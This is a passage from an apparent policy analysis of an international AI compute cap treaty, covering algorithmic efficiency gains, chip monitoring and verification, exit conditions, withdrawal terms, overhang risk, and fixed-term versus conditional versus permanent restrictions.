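The usual figure of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance comes from a study of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported that this compute had halved about every eight months, but it covered only pretraining. In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the yearly fall for all training at around tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author, Anson Ho, warned that his guess might change from day to day.

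MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate, finding that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year. In the comments on the full post, a critic noted that the detailed results ranged from about 1 to more than 19,000 and took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic's own forecast still implied a factor of about 13 a year.

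Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap on the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI interprets those experiments as implying progress of only 2.23 times a year for runs of 10^23 operations, although that figure is extrapolated from runs at least 100,000 times smaller.

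| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | Basis | Years until a 100-fold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | Experiments on scale | 5.7 |
| 3 | Pretraining, historical | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation for catching up | 1.5 |
| 50 | Top of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 |

The catch-up rate matters most for a cap set below today's frontier, because models above the cap already exist and developers can learn from them. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. A treaty that lets people keep using old models would have to stop them from training new models to imitate the old ones.

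If regulators responded by dividing the cap by *g* every year, it would soon fall low enough to cover equipment that nobody can realistically police. If *g* is 10, MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations would fall to 10^21 within three years. That is a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty starts to require monitoring, and sixteen H100 chips could reach it in less than a day.

This is the case for limiting research as well. If limits cut the rate of progress from 10-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the 100-fold margin would last about eleven years instead of two. Research limits would also be the hardest part of a treaty to enforce, because ideas leave no trace that satellites can detect. MIRI's plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which become less effective as AI systems do more of the research.

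### Finding the chips and watching them

The 1963 ban held partly because governments could detect most forbidden explosions from abroad. AI training is only partly detectable from abroad. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide chip monitoring into tracking new chips, watching known chips and finding hidden ones. They think tracking new chips is feasible today because TSMC and ASML dominate their markets and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

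Watching known chips is harder, but inspectors would have several methods:

- They could require slow connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster ones than running a finished model does.
- They could repeat part of a declared job and compare the results.
- They could have the chips switched off, and check that they stayed off, if nothing else gave enough assurance.

Newer training methods need less communication between chips, so slow connections may not limit training for long. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Power monitoring and physical inspection are ready now. Tamper-resistant chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the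 data centre's operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

Hidden chips are the weakest point. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The table shows how long clusters of these sizes would take to reach two proposed caps, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. MIRI proposes the lower cap, and Aguirre and, separately, Miotti and colleagues propose the higher one.

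| H100 chips | Chance of detection from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 4 months | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless concealed | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing the higher cap. Governments would need sales records, informants and police powers to enforce the lower one. But the higher cap allows training runs a thousand times larger. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, regulators would have to reduce it to the level of the lower cap within three years to keep the same protection.

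Records could account for most of the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But they do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is the most important political question.

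AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes an answer that needs no new technology. Each country would put inspectors inside the other's AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. The article compares this to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. It plays down the loss of trade secrets because the two governments can probably steal them anyway.

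The comparison is weaker than it looks because inspecting AI companies could reveal more than counting warheads does. A rival who read a company's experiment logs might learn how to train a better model. Fear of exposing commercial secrets helped defeat the biological weapons protocol. Still, inspectors who can read those logs could enforce limits on research, which they could not do by counting chips alone. Verifying limits on AI looks more feasible than verifying a ban on biological weapons, but much more intrusive than the monitoring behind the 1963 nuclear test ban.

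### Who certifies the exit, and what happens until then

The recombinant DNA pause could end because scientists had a way to meet its condition and a conference to judge whether they had met it. The 2015 conditions on embryo editing did not specify who would judge whether they were met. MIRI's suggested conditions for AI include an established consensus that alignment methods work, but they also don't specify who would declare that consensus. Under the draft's voting rules, the decision would fall to the United States and China, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

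The evidence needed to lift a restriction would also be harder to get for AI. Researchers could test weakened bacteria without releasing a dangerous strain, but a method that keeps one model under control may fail on a more capable one. Governments could reduce this problem by raising the cap slightly and testing the resulting models before raising it again. The American recombinant DNA rules were loosened in a similar way. An exit condition can therefore carry over if governments certify one step at a time, though even a small step could produce a model they can't control.

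Whaling shows how well a restriction can last when it continues by default. But a compute cap, unlike most restrictions, gradually loosens if left unchanged, because the systems it permits become more capable. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can make an urgent change to the cap immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. A treaty could instead lower the cap on a schedule unless both governments voted to hold it steady.

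Someone must also be able to change the details of the rules quickly. The NIH committee revised its recombinant DNA rules about every three months, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have argued over verification for decades. Regulators on both sides have some practice at updating AI rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval, and the Carnegie Endowment describes China's mandatory registration and testing system as flexible and constantly evolving. This feature carries over and matters more for AI than it did for DNA. But a body that can loosen rules quickly will attract heavy lobbying, so it would be safer to let it tighten rules on its own and require both governments' consent to loosen them.

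### Permitted uses, departures and private companies

The laser protocol let armies keep using laser rangefinders, and the 1963 treaty let weapons laboratories keep testing underground. An AI treaty could similarly allow people to use existing models and to build specialised systems for medicine or driving. MIRI's draft would let its technical body authorise some training above the cap for such purposes.

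That would preserve much of AI's present value, but the permitted uses might undermine the restriction, as underground testing did. MIRI researchers judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough to advance superintelligence research much, so they concentrated on restricting training. By September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A treaty written now would also have to limit what finished models may be used for, which inspectors would find much harder to check than whether anyone is training a new model.

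Withdrawal terms carry over less well. Three months' notice may be enough for a treaty on biological weapons, but a country leaving an AI treaty could begin a forbidden training run as soon as its notice expired, using chips it already had. MIRI therefore proposes twelve months' notice and would require a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If that state later tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Such terms might restrain a small country, but the United States and China would be the hardest members to coerce, and their departure would matter most. If either left, the longer notice would mainly give the other time to prepare.

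Covering private companies should be easier. American pauses on pathogen research worked through federal grants and missed privately funded laboratories, but governments can regulate companies directly. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 that bound its chemical companies. It also places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Frontier AI companies are few and large, and they depend on data centres that cannot easily move. Of all the features, coverage of private companies probably carries over best, at least while frontier training requires so many chips.

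### Does a pause store up progress?

A pause could backfire if computing power builds up while it lasts, which is called an overhang. Suppose governments stop companies from training more capable models for five years while chips keep improving. When the pause ends, companies could use all the accumulated computing power at once. Capabilities might then jump, leaving safety researchers less time with each generation of models than if progress had been steady.

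AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid catching up. The nearest example was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend. Fibre-optic cables matched the pattern more closely, but their pause came from technical difficulties rather than a ban.

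AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhang is rare: governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules, investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and demand for the field's inputs falls. The fall in demand applies strongly to AI, since AI companies are among the main buyers of the chips that would supposedly keep improving during a pause.

The search makes it less likely that overhang is the normal result, but cannot rule that out, because governments have seldom banned a technology and then fully lifted the ban. Those graphs also do not include the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, a worrying case that ended in a burst of Soviet tests.

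How much developers could scale up training after a pause depends on whether the chip supply keeps growing and algorithms keep improving during it. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. If the compute available for training kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, and algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer could resume with the equivalent of 144 times as much compute (4² × 3²). The figure would be 16 if the pause also stopped research on algorithms, and there would be no increase if the supply of chips stopped growing too.

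MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms and better chips but lets factories keep making existing designs, so some computing power would still accumulate. Halting chip production would reduce that accumulation, but it would also deprive everyone of chips for permitted uses, and companies would resist it fiercely.

### Obstacles that earlier bans did not face together

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No company had nearly as much at stake in recombinant DNA in 1974. Countries also have unequal stakes. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A joint halt would therefore cost American companies more revenue, and might appeal to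 China for that reason. Letting companies keep selling existing models would reduce the loss, but it would not justify the data centres they are building for the next ones.

Dual use is more extensive in AI than in biology. The same AI model may write software, tutor children and help someone attack a computer network, so governments cannot ban it without also losing its useful applications.

Software can also be copied, so nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, whereas inspectors can watch a state destroy its chemical weapons. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than MIRI's cap allows and had released many of them openly. For these models, MIRI's draft therefore limits only further training.

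The pace of AI leaves little time for diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a question about its compliance, and MIRI's draft allows five. But the draft's review conferences would meet only every three years. If training became ten times more efficient each year, it would become a thousand times more efficient between conferences.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes each of these problems worse. A country that suspects its rival of cheating will worry that the rival could gain a lasting advantage before anyone proves it. The superpowers had similar fears about nuclear weapons, but an extra test seldom changed the balance between them, whereas a secret lead in superintelligence might.

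### A fixed term, a condition or a permanent ban

The table compares three forms that an agreement could take, assuming that each has the same cap and the same inspectors.

| | Fixed term | Conditional moratorium | Permanent ban with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody decides anything | It ends | It continues | It continues |
| What allows training to resume | The date | A finding that the condition holds | An amendment |
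| Updating the cap | Seldom needed if the term is short | Needed regularly | Needed regularly |
| Stored-up progress | Probably the most, since companies can prepare for the date | Less | Probably the least |
| Commercial and political resistance | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Reason for a rival to leave | Weak near the end, when waiting is easier | Grows if the condition seems impossible | Grows if the benefits of AI become clearer |

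A **permanent ban with reviews** makes most sense if no test could ever show that superintelligence was safe, or if people would not want it even if it were safe. Investors and researchers would have good reason to move to other work, which would reduce lobbying and the overhang. Reviews would let members update the cap and the list of permitted uses without renegotiating the ban itself. Governments would be hard to persuade, because few will give up a technology for good when they do not know what it could do for them or their rivals, and a ban they signed reluctantly might not survive its first serious challenge.

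The best argument for a **conditional moratorium** is that nobody knows how long alignment research will take. An end date chosen today would almost certainly be wrong, while a condition lets the restriction last as long as the danger does. It also gives AI companies a reason to fund safety research, since results would end the moratorium sooner. These benefits depend on someone being able to certify that the condition has been met. If the condition is vague, supporters could prolong the moratorium indefinitely, and companies would soon treat it as a permanent ban and fight it as one.

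A **fixed term** is the easiest to accept. Koremenos's research on treaties suggests that governments take on more demanding obligations when they know they can renegotiate. Two or three years would be long enough to test inspections and see whether the other side complied, and short enough that a 100-fold margin might last without much adjustment. The weakness of a fixed term is that anyone who wants to resume can wait for it to expire while stockpiling chips and ideas.

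An AI agreement could limit that weakness by adopting a rule from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members could extend it but not let it expire. The agreement's first term could be much shorter than the treaty's. The two governments would know they could renegotiate, but neither could end the restriction just by refusing to vote.
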